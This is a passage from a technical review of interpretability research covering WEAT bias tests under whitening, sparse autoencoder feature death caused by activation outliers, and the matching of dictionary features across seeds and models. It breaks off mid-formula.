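The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures whether a model associates some groups with some attributes, for example European-American names with pleasant words. Each name's score is its average cosine with pleasant words minus its average cosine with unpleasant words. The effect size is the difference between the average scores of two groups of names, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over all the names.

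In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) ran ten standard versions of this test on seven models, with and without whitening. They estimated the covariance from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in over 30% of the 70 test-model combinations, and it raised some effect sizes and lowered others.

The results must have changed because whitening gives different weights to the directions that separate the groups of words. A high average cosine alone can't explain the change. If anisotropy raised every cosine by the same amount, the subtraction would cancel the increase, and if it shrank all the differences by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the shrinkage.

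The study has no independent measure of how biased each model is, so it can't show directly which results are right. Whitening improved performance on standard word-similarity tests for the most anisotropic models, such as GPT-2, whose random activations had an average cosine of 0.997. This is a good reason to prefer the whitened results for those models. For the less anisotropic ones, whitening could also have changed a result by amplifying noise. Some of the word lists contain only six to eight words, so a result near the significance threshold could cross it after any moderate change in the weighting. Repeating the test with a covariance matrix estimated from a different set of texts would show how many of the changes are stable.

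## Training sparse autoencoders on activations with outliers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary mainly by reducing squared error, so large values in an activation have a large influence on what it learns. It turns an activation $x$ with $d$ coordinates into $n$ feature strengths $f$, usually with $n$ much larger than $d$, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b$$

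Row $w_i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ detects feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the dictionary. The bias $b$ shifts the origin. In a ReLU SAE, $\sigma$ is a ReLU and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the second term pushes most strengths to zero. A Top-K SAE drops this penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest positive strengths for each activation.

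### What a rotation changes

Suppose we rotate every activation by $R$, and replace $W_{\text{enc}}$ by $W_{\text{enc}}R^\top$, $b$ by $Rb$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ by $R\,W_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder then computes

$$W_{\text{enc}}R^\top(Rx - Rb) = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)$$

so every feature has the same strength as before. The reconstruction becomes $R\hat{x}$, and its distance from $Rx$ equals the old distance between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. Every SAE for the original activations therefore has a rotated twin with exactly the same loss.

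Random initialisation has no preferred axes either, since each $w_i$ usually starts as a random unit vector and the biases start at zero.

The two SAEs would remain rotated copies of each other throughout training with gradient descent, but not with Adam, because Adam rescales each weight's step separately. Singh measured this kind of effect on a simpler problem, fitting a matrix as a product of two factors. With the data and starting weights fixed, a dense rotation changed the matrix that Adam found by about a third of its size. Reordering coordinates and flipping signs changed Adam's result by no more than rounding error, and gradient descent gave the same result in every case.

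Singh also concludes that no basis can be best for Adam on average over random starts, but this result doesn't carry over to SAEs. In Singh's problem, the rotation acts on hidden coordinates between the two factors, and the data aren't expressed in those coordinates. In an SAE, the rotation acts on the data, which have a mean and outliers in particular directions, so Adam could do better in some bases than in others.

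### Features that are dead before training starts

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) studies dead features, which never activate on any input. Autoencoders trained with identical settings had almost no dead features on GPT-2, but 72% of their features were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. The paper traces the difference to persistent outliers, which are coordinates with a large, nearly constant value on every token, rather than to massive activations.

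When training starts with zero biases, the input to feature $i$ is $w_i \cdot x$. With $\mu$ for the mean activation, it splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every token, while the signal depends on the text. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate has a shift of −10. If its signal never exceeds 10, the feature never fires. A feature with a weight of +0.01 fires on almost every token.

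Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ here is the list of the coordinates' standard deviations. Because $w_i$ is a random unit vector, the shifts of different features are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. A typical signal has standard deviation $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Among 100,000 Gaussian draws, the largest is about $C = 4.26$ standard deviations above the mean, so a feature is dead if its shift is more than $C$ signal standard deviations below zero. The share of such features is

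$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The number of coordinates cancels out.

In a Top-K SAE, a feature must also rank among the $k$ strongest on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, the features with the largest shifts win on nearly every token, and the total share of dead features is approximately

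$$P(\text{dead in a Top-K SAE}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right) \qquad\text{with}\qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

For $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, the values they used most, $t_k$ is 2.42. The table applies both formulas to the earlier example of a stream with 4,096 coordinates, where one coordinate is constant and the others are independent noise with variance 1.

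| Constant value | $\gamma$ | Average cosine of unrelated tokens | Dead by ReLU | Dead in a Top-K SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.71 | 0.3% | 38% (rough) |
| 300 | 4.7 | 0.96 | 18% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 15.6 | 0.996 | 39% | 98% |

The Top-K formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3. The average cosine in the third column is $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, so $\gamma$ and the average cosine measure the same property of the activations.

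Both are rotation-invariant, because they depend only on the length of $\mu$ and the total variance, $\|\sigma\|^2$. Rotating the activations would remove the outlier coordinate but leave the expected number of dead features unchanged. So the initial deaths come from a long mean vector, whether or not it lies along an axis. Simon and colleagues similarly note that one coordinate with a mean of 1,000 has the same effect as ten with a mean of 316 each.

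They tested $\gamma$ on 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models. Its rank correlation with the share of dead features at initialisation was 0.89 for death by Top-K and 0.82 for death by ReLU. For these measurements they first normalised each token's activation vector, because differences in length between vectors inflate $\|\sigma\|$ but don't affect which features rank highest on a given token. Without this step, the correlation was negative (−0.61) across the layers of DINOv3-7B, a vision model.

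The ReLU formula overestimates how many features die in layers with heavy-tailed activations. In layer 29 of ESM3, a protein model, the largest signal among 100,000 samples was typically about 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3, so features that the formula counts as dead can still activate.

Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without any dead features on all the language models in their main comparison, although 67.5% of features in one layer of ModernBERT were dead at initialisation. The only language models they used were GPT-2, two small Pythia models and two versions of ModernBERT, so the result is only weak evidence about larger Llama or Qwen models.

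### Why training revives them slowly

A dead feature gets no gradient on its own weights, so it can only revive if something else changes. Features that are dead because others always outrank them in the Top-K selection revive when the activations of those other features shrink, which took about 200,000 steps on synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$. Features whose input is always negative revive only as the bias $b$ learns the mean. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these features never revived.

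The bias approaches the mean slowly when $\gamma$ is high. For $\gamma$ up to 5, it reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. For $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it had reached only 50% to 70% after 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of features were still dead. AuxK, a common remedy that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss, did not make the bias converge faster.

One reason the bias is slow to learn the mean is that the active features learn to reconstruct it first, which leaves little error for the bias to correct. At $\gamma = 20$, the bias reached 99% of the mean in 120,000 steps when Simon and colleagues froze all the features, but only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

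Alignment with the axes may matter at this stage, although it doesn't at initialisation. This is an inference from Adam's update rule, not a published result. When the gradient keeps the same sign, Adam moves each entry of the bias by about the learning rate at every step. At a learning rate of 0.001, an offset of 100 on a single coordinate takes about 100,000 steps to learn. If an offset of the same norm is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each entry has to move only 1.56, which takes about 1,600 steps.

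The measurements on AlphaFold3 are consistent with such a speed limit. Its mean activation has a length of about 80,000, and after 100,000 steps the bias had learned less than 0.3% of it. At a learning rate of 0.001, one entry of the bias can move about 100 in that many steps, or 0.13% of 80,000. But a lower learning rate with a mean spread over more coordinates would fit the measurements equally well.

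Simon and colleagues also trained with SignSGD, which moves every parameter by the same amount at each step. The bias still learned long mean vectors more slowly than short ones, and they conclude that the problem is structural rather than an artefact of the optimiser. But SignSGD, like Adam, limits how far each entry of the bias can move per step, and their synthetic offset always lay on one coordinate, so the experiment can't show whether the offset's alignment with a coordinate axis matters.

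The full 64-fold speed-up is also unlikely. If the mean is spread over all the coordinates, every weight in $w_i$ can contribute to learning it, so the features that compete with the bias can learn it up to 64 times faster too. Repeating the synthetic experiment with rotated data would show how much faster the bias learns the mean.

### Centring and its limits

If the bias starts at $\mu$, the shift disappears and the bias doesn't have to learn the mean. This reduced the share of dead features at initialisation from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Simon and colleagues also checked how many of 187 biological concepts had a matching feature in ESM3. A centred SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of them, while an uncentred one with 8,192 features captured 73.

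The choice of centre matters when a few tokens have extreme activations. In one layer of DINOv3-B, 58% of features were dead without centring and 92% were dead after subtracting the mean, which the extreme tokens had pulled away from the rest. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all activations, left none dead. The geometric median is rotation-equivariant, so centring with it works equally well in every rotated basis. Simon and colleagues describe it as affine-equivariant, which is too strong because stretching the space changes which distances are large.

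Tokens with unusually long activations can also make a poor SAE look good. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, a standard SAE on GPT-2 left only 0.4% of the total variance unexplained, but 13.7% of the variance on the other tokens. So those other tokens must account for at most about 3% of the total variance. Rotation doesn't change squared errors, so it wouldn't reveal or fix this problem. One remedy the paper tests is to leave out training activations whose length after centring exceeds ten times the median.

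Some researchers instead use the model's own normalisation. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes a birdsong model in which coordinate 296 of 1,024 had values between about 2,500 and 4,600, while most others were between -10 and 10. About 80% of SAE features were dead from the start. Recording activations after LayerNorm solved the problem, because LayerNorm's learned gain on that coordinate was close to zero.

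This fix depends on the outlier lying on one coordinate with a small gain. It would probably fail in a model like Qwen3-4B, where the outlier coordinates seem to have the largest gains. The group's claim that later layers never "see" the outlier is only partly true, because a value of 3,500 among 1,024 coordinates raises LayerNorm's denominator to about 109, which shrinks every other coordinate.

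Centring isn't enough to prevent dead features when a few directions carry nearly all the variance. In Evo1, a model trained on DNA, 4 of 4,096 principal components carry 99% of the variance. Top-K almost never selects features that don't align with these components, and 73% of features were still dead at initialisation after centring. Standardising, which doesn't remove correlations between coordinates, reduced this to 49%, and PCA whitening reduced it to zero.

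### Whitening before training

Whitening can also improve SAEs that have few dead features. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) trained SAEs with and without PCA whitening on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and evaluated them on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. The table shows averages over dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and the two models.

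| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-K | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a concept from one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Disrupting one class without affecting others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preserving the model's predictions | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

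The second and third rows measure disentanglement, which is whether researchers can delete the features for one concept without disturbing others. Whitening improved these scores significantly only for ReLU SAEs. The 372% improvement in the third row starts from a score of just 0.021, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below the ordinary Top-K ones. The improvement in single-feature probing is more convincing because it occurred in both types of SAE.

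It isn't clear why whitening helps. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that it worsens reconstruction because it gives noisy directions the same importance as the others. That would follow if they computed the loss on whitened activations, but they describe undoing the whitening first. In that case, directions with high variance still count most in the loss, and whitening mainly changes how training reaches a solution and how the sparsity penalty weighs different features.

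PCA whitening also changes the axes, since it expresses activations in principal components. If $E$ holds the principal directions and the diagonal matrix $D$ their variances, rotating the activations turns $E$ into $RE$, and the whitened activation becomes

$$D^{-1/2}(RE)^\top(Rx - R\mu) = D^{-1/2}E^\top(x - \mu)$$

which is what it was before. An SAE trained on these values learns the same features whatever basis the model used, even with Adam, provided the variances are distinct. (The signs of the principal directions are arbitrary, but flipping them doesn't affect Adam.) The gains could therefore come partly from the new axes. Comparing PCA whitening with ZCA whitening, which keeps the original axes, would help separate the two effects.

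### Scoring features by cosine

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, change how the encoder detects features. An ordinary encoder uses a dot product, which grows with the length of the activation. They centre the activation, $x_c = x - b$, and score feature $i$ by

$$s_i(x) = e^{\beta}\,\|x_c\|^a \cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

where training learns the exponent $a$ and the scale $\beta$. With $a = 1$ this is an ordinary dot product up to scale, and with $a = 0$ it depends only on direction. Both versions are rotation-invariant.

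On layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, a single shared exponent settled at about 0.26. When each feature had its own exponent, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Using separate exponents raised single-feature probing accuracy from 66.7% to 81.3%, with the same overall reconstruction quality. Features in the ordinary SAE that had no counterpart in the cosine version fired mostly on long activation vectors, with 86% of their firings on the quarter of tokens whose vectors were longest.

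Naihin and Stambler take the small exponents as evidence that training favors direction over length, but they started $a$ at 0 in these runs, which weakens that evidence. The cosine SAE was worse than the ordinary SAE at detecting sentiment, and it lost its advantage in deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm. A language model judged about 20% of features interpretable in each kind of SAE, so the cosine version seems to cover more of the tested concepts without making the average feature easier to interpret.

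They report that the ordinary SAE reconstructs the longest quarter of activations at 9.5 times their real length, yet explains 77% of the variance overall. These figures are hard to reconcile, because errors that large on a quarter of the tokens should push the variance explained far below zero. The two numbers probably come from different tokens or different ways of averaging.

Their main argument for the cosine is that RMSNorm discards the length of $x$ before the model reads it, but their score mostly ignores a different length, that of $x_c$. Suppose the mean has length 100 and two activations differ from it by 5 and 10 in the same perpendicular direction. After RMSNorm they lie about 2.9 and 5.7 degrees from the mean, so the model can distinguish them, but their centred cosines with any feature are identical. Some of the information that the cosine score mostly ignores is therefore available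 to the model.

### What dense features represent

Besides dead features, SAEs often have dense ones, which activate on more than 10% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many dense features have a function in the model, which suggests that these do more than reconstruct outliers.

"Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs" removed the directions of an SAE's dense features from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few dense features. Removing the directions of equally many sparse features did not have this effect. Dense features therefore come from something in the activations and not from chance in training. The experiment doesn't show that dense features are meaningful, because a meaningless direction with high variance would give the same result.

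Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A feature's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. The pairing also distinguishes these features from those that fire on everything because of a large constant shift.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified several kinds of dense features. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others distinguish nouns, verbs and other content words from function words, or promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. A group in the middle layers seems to track the current topic, so the same feature can stand for casinos in one text and healthcare in another. In most layers, one pair of features mainly reconstructs the first principal component, and its meaning is unclear. This pair is the most likely to reflect outliers, but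 the researchers don't compare it with the outlier coordinates. More than half of the dense features remain unexplained.

For about 40% of dense features at layer 25, more than a fifth of the length of $w_i$ lies in ten directions that have almost no direct effect on the output head's token scores. Some of these features affect the model's confidence through RMSNorm. A larger activation along one of these directions makes RMSNorm scale down the other components, which brings the token scores closer together. Removing one pair of these features made predictions more confident, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers held RMSNorm's scale fixed. So a direction can affect the model's predictions by changing the activation's length, even if it carries almost no information about which token comes next.

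### The missing rotation control

No published experiment seems to have trained SAEs on the same activations with and without a random rotation. The closest is in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, where McCann (2026) transferred SAE dictionaries between independently trained transformers by fitting the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's and applying it to the dictionary, without retraining. Successful transfer shows that a dictionary still works after a suitable rotation, as the algebra predicts, but it doesn't show that Adam would have learned the same dictionary from rotated data.

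McCann also claims that the models' bases differ by an essentially uniform random rotation. This can't be true of large outliers that lie on single coordinates in both models, since such a rotation would spread one model's outlier over all the coordinates of the other.

A proper control would rotate the activations and the SAE's initial weights together, train the original and rotated versions with Adam on the same data in the same order, and rotate the second dictionary back before comparing it with the first. A third version that only reorders coordinates and flips signs should match the original up to rounding, so comparing those two would show how much of the rotated version's difference comes from numerical noise.

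A rotation could change many of an SAE's features without affecting its benchmark scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns are partly random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs. If such different dictionaries can score almost the same, researchers would have to compare the features themselves to see what a rotation changed.

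## Matching dictionary features by cosine

To check whether two SAEs have learned the same features, researchers usually compare their decoder vectors, the directions in which the features write. They scale every decoder vector to length 1 and compute the cosine between each feature $i$ of one SAE and each feature $j$ of the other, which is then the dot product $d_i \cdot d'_j$. An SAE's features come in no particular order, so researchers match them using one of two rules. The first pairs each feature with its highest-cosine match in the other dictionary, so several features can share a partner. The second uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total cosine. A pair counts as the same feature if its cosine reaches a threshold, usually 0.7.

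For dictionaries of equal size, the choice of rule hardly matters. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the sets of features matched by the two rules overlapped by 98%. The threshold looks strict, because under the isotropic null the best match among 131,000 unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07.

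### How many features reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its decoder vector and its encoder vector were both matched to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of them. On an MLP in Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

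Many of the unshared features had good automatic explanations, so a single SAE probably misses some interpretable features. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU SAEs were more stable than Top-K ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 Top-K SAEs with 16,384 features each on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. They took the features of one SAE and counted how often each reappeared in the other 95. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. They call the second group unstable. Removing unstable features hurt reconstruction less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable.

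They argue that many unstable features come from a region of the space that every SAE finds but divides differently. In a toy model with 32 dimensions, they placed 80 true features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the maximum, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features also captured another SAE's unstable features well.

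The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than the evidence from the toy model. In GPT-2, 59% to 65% of the 768 coordinates is still 450 to 500 dimensions, a much looser constraint than a plane. Some of the gap between stable and unstable features may also come from group size. There are about five times as many stable features, and a smaller set of vectors has a lower effective rank even when the vectors are random.

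Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features in crowded parts of the space are more stable, meaning they are more likely to reappear in SAEs trained with different seeds. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds, and measured crowding as a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one is more crowded about 82% of the time. Comparing how often the two features activate identifies the stable one only 61% of the time.

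The share of stable features depended strongly on $k$, the number of features active at once. It was 64% for $k = 64$ and 56% for $k = 128$, but 3% for $k = 256$, where most features were dead. Among live features at $k = 256$, it was only about 16%.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried to make features more stable by penalising large weights. On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that three seeds had in common from under 2% to about 35%. But at $k = 40$ it also left only 1,699 live features, compared with 16,384 without the penalty, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn similar features, but they didn't test this.

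Both groups trained Top-K SAEs on the same layer of the same model. Yet without the penalty, fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's features had a decoder match above 0.7, while 64% of Lim and colleagues' features had one in each of the other two seeds. The SAEs differed in dictionary size and sparsity, and possibly in how long they were trained. A figure such as 30% therefore depends on how the SAE was trained as much as on the language model.

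### How outliers could bias the count

A cosine of 0.7 looks safe under the isotropic null because the null assumes that decoder vectors have no direction in common. They may well have one if the activations have a large mean. If the SAE's bias hasn't learned the mean, the features have to reconstruct it, and many decoder vectors can then have a component in its direction.

Let $u$ be the shared direction, with length 1, and split each decoder vector into a part along $u$ and a part perpendicular to it:

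$$d_i = a_i\,u + \sqrt{1-a_i^2}\;v_i$$

If two decoder vectors have the same $a$, their cosine is $a^2 + (1-a^2)\,v_i \cdot v_j$. When the shared direction makes up 70% of the squared length, the cosine is 0.7 even if the remaining parts are perpendicular. When it makes up 50%, the remaining parts need a cosine of only 0.4 for the pair to reach the 0.7 threshold.

A shared direction can also hide a match. In the following example, coordinate 1 is the outlier, and the last column shows the cosine after deleting that coordinate.

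| Pair | Feature in SAE 1 | Feature in SAE 2 | Cosine | Without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same feature | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Different features, same outlier part | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Same feature, outlier part in one SAE only | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.45 | 1 |

One-to-one assignment only partly protects against the false match in the second row. If both features have true counterparts, the algorithm will usually find them. But it also has to pair features that have none, and a shared outlier part can raise the cosine of those pairs above 0.7.

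Uneven variance across coordinates causes a related problem, even without a shared mean. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one coordinate and 1 along another. The decoder vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a cosine of 0.92, so they count as one feature even though they have opposite signs on the second coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a cosine of −0.6. Which cosine is the better measure depends on whether the model uses the second coordinate or whether that coordinate is mostly noise.

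### Repeating the count without the outlier

The simplest control is to estimate $u$ from the activations, replace each decoder vector $d$ by $d - (u \cdot d)\,u$, rescale it to length 1 and match again. A version for uneven variance multiplies the decoder vectors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. The activations have to be centred before the SAE is trained, because a decoder vector describes a change in the activation, and subtracting the mean activation from it would make no sense.

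It would also help to measure how many matches the outlier alone can produce. Lim and colleagues rotated one of two dictionaries at random and found that no pair reached 0.7. Dense packing therefore doesn't create matches by itself, but the rotation also separated any outlier direction the dictionaries shared. A better test of the outlier's effect would keep $u$ fixed and rotate only the directions perpendicular to it. Any pair that still reached 0.7 would match because of the outlier.

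None of these studies of seed stability seems to have counted its matches again in this way. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) comes closest. It examined archetypal SAEs, which build each decoder vector as a weighted average of fixed cluster centres of the activations. Before centring, the average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36 in Pythia-160M and 0.30 in DINOv2, a vision model. After centring, both averages were close to zero.

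That confirms that a shared mean can make potential dictionary directions look alike, but cluster centres are average activations and contain the mean by construction, while trained decoder vectors don't have to. Centring makes the size-weighted sum of the cluster centres zero, so their average cosine would be close to zero even if they all lay along one line. An average near zero therefore doesn't show that the centres spread evenly in all directions, though Brzozowski and Chung suggest it does.

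Brzozowski and Chung's training runs are more informative about ordinary SAEs. They trained two Top-K SAEs from different random weights on centred activations from Pythia-160M. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine between a feature and its best match was about 0.83. Because the activations were centred, a shared mean can't explain this agreement, although directions of high variance still could. Archetypal SAEs reached only about 0.65 when they also started from different weights. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that the stability reported for archetypal SAEs came from giving every run the same starting dictionary.

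They reject standardising as a correction because they consider the stored basis of the residual stream arbitrary. Outlier coordinates show that the basis isn't statistically arbitrary, but whitening would avoid the disagreement.

Gerasimov and colleagues used whitening during training, giving more weight to errors in low-variance directions. This made features more stable but reconstruction considerably worse. Because whitening during training changes which features the SAE learns, their results don't show how many of the original matches were due to outliers.

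The best evidence that most matches are real comes from the features' activations. Lim and colleagues correlated the strengths of matched features over the same tokens and found a median of 0.90. For the second-best match, the median was at most 0.03. There would be no reason to expect two features to fire on the same tokens if they shared only an outlier part. Lim and colleagues kept the first token of each sequence, whose activation in GPT-2 was 34 times as long as the median, and didn't test the effect of removing it. But if that token drove the correlations, the second-best matches would probably correlate too.

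Massive activations may also affect the 30% figure for Llama 3 8B less, because it comes from the output of a single MLP, and only a few blocks write or erase these activations. In any case, false matches would raise this figure, so they can't explain why it is so low.

### Dictionaries from different models

All these comparisons are between SAEs trained on the same model, so their decoder vectors share a basis. Between separately trained models, raw decoder cosines don't measure whether features match. If the second model is a copy of the first with its residual stream rotated by a random matrix $R$, the feature $d_i$ becomes $R\,d_i$, and the cosine between the two is typically close to zero. A search for cosines above 0.7 would find no matches, even though the models share every feature. Lim and colleagues' rotated dictionary is an example of this.

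Outliers in real models lie on individual coordinates, but which coordinates they occupy depends on the random seed. Features that write massive activations in two models could therefore be perpendicular despite having the same role, so raw cosine is still an unreliable way to match them.

Matching features by their activations avoids the need for a common basis. Researchers run both models on the same text and correlate the activation of feature $i$ in one SAE with that of feature $j$ in the other, token by token. The models can have different widths, but their tokens have to line up.

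Outliers can distort this measure too. Suppose two features vary independently with variance 1, except that both have a strength of 50 on the first token of every 100. Their correlation is 0.96, but it drops to zero if we leave out those tokens.

Another way is to fit a rotation between the models. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' centred activations for the same tokens, the best rotation is the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimises

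$$\|X - YQ\|_F$$

The orthogonal matrix $Q$ that minimizes $\|YQ - X\|_F$ is $Q = UV^\top$, where $Y^\top X = U S V^\top$ is a singular value decomposition. One can then map each decoder vector $d'_j$ of the second model to $Q^\top d'_j$ and compare it with the first model's decoder vectors by cosine. When the second model is a rotated copy of the first, the fit recovers the rotation $R$ exactly as long as the activations vary in every direction. McCann used a fitted rotation to transfer dictionaries between transformers.

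The fit minimises squared error, so directions with high variance dominate it. If the first tokens carry nearly all the variance, $Q$ may align the massive activations well and the rest of the space poorly. Identical features could then have low cosines after the rotation because the fit was poor. The rotation also has millions of free parameters in a large model, so it should be tested on held-out tokens.

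### When the axes carry structure

A fitted rotation treats any difference between two models' axes as irrelevant. In the residual stream the architecture justifies this, but in a layer with a ReLU it can hide real similarities. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, propose a measure that ignores the order of the neurons but not their axes. Let $x_i$ be the activations of neuron $i$ over many inputs, centred and scaled to length 1, so that $x_i \cdot y_j$ is the correlation between two neurons. The similarity score is

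$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\; x_i \cdot y_j$$

The entries of $P$ are non-negative, and each row sums to $1/N_x$ and each column to $1/N_y$, where $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of neurons in the two networks. If the networks are the same size, $s$ is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching. Otherwise, a neuron can divide its weight among several partners. The corresponding distance is called the soft matching distance.

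Best-match scores are misleading when the two sets being compared differ in size. Suppose networks X and Y have three neurons each, all six unrelated, and network Z contains all six. Matching each neuron in the smaller network to its best partner in Z gives both X and Y a perfect score, even though X and Y have nothing in common. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5. The same problem affects SAEs, because a larger dictionary gives every feature more chances of a match.

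Khosla and Williams used the score to test whether separately trained image networks arrive at similar axes. They gradually rotated one network's activations, from no rotation to a completely random one, and recomputed the similarity at each step. The similarity fell steadily in both early and late layers, whereas rotation should make no difference on average if the axes were arbitrary. It fell for networks with different random seeds, different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and different training images. CKA and the fitted rotation would give the same value at every step.

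This is good evidence for privileged axes in convolutional networks, which apply a ReLU to each neuron separately. The same inference doesn't hold for the residual stream, where a similar fall could come from a few outlier coordinates and wouldn't show whether the others are privileged. Adam also treats a coordinate and its negative alike, so two models could store the same quantity with opposite signs. Soft matching would miss the match unless it used absolute correlations.

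The biological evidence in the paper is weaker. Khosla and Williams compared four image networks with brain scans of four people who viewed 1,000 images. Linear regression predicted activity in three visual pathways about equally well from all the networks. Soft matching scores were higher for convolutional networks than for transformers, and higher for the ventral pathway, which neuroscientists associate with object recognition, than for the other two. So a measure that depends on the axes can separate hypotheses that regression can't. But each point in a brain scan pools signals from a very large number of neurons, so the result doesn't show that the tuning of single neurons is similar in brains and networks.

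### Do matched features have the same effect?

Even a correct match between directions leaves open whether the two features do the same thing in the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution from every token at one layer, ran the rest of the model and recorded the change $\delta$ in its output. Removing the matched feature from an SAE with a different seed gave a second change $\delta'$. The pair passed if

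$$\frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25$$

where the sums run over 500 images. A matched feature with exactly half the effect would just pass. Li used five SAEs in each of three settings and scored 2,560 matched pairs per setting.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
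| Pairs that passed | 304 (12% of all pairs) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pass rate for pairs above 0.7 | 59% | 79% | 89% |

Here "both cosines" means the cosine between the two features' decoder vectors and the cosine between their encoder vectors. In these settings, no pair passed if either cosine was 0.7 or lower. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random. So the usual threshold finds related features, but 11% to 41% of the pairs above it had clearly different effects.

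A formula in the paper helps to explain why 0.7 is too low. The same error, measured at the layer where the features write, is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

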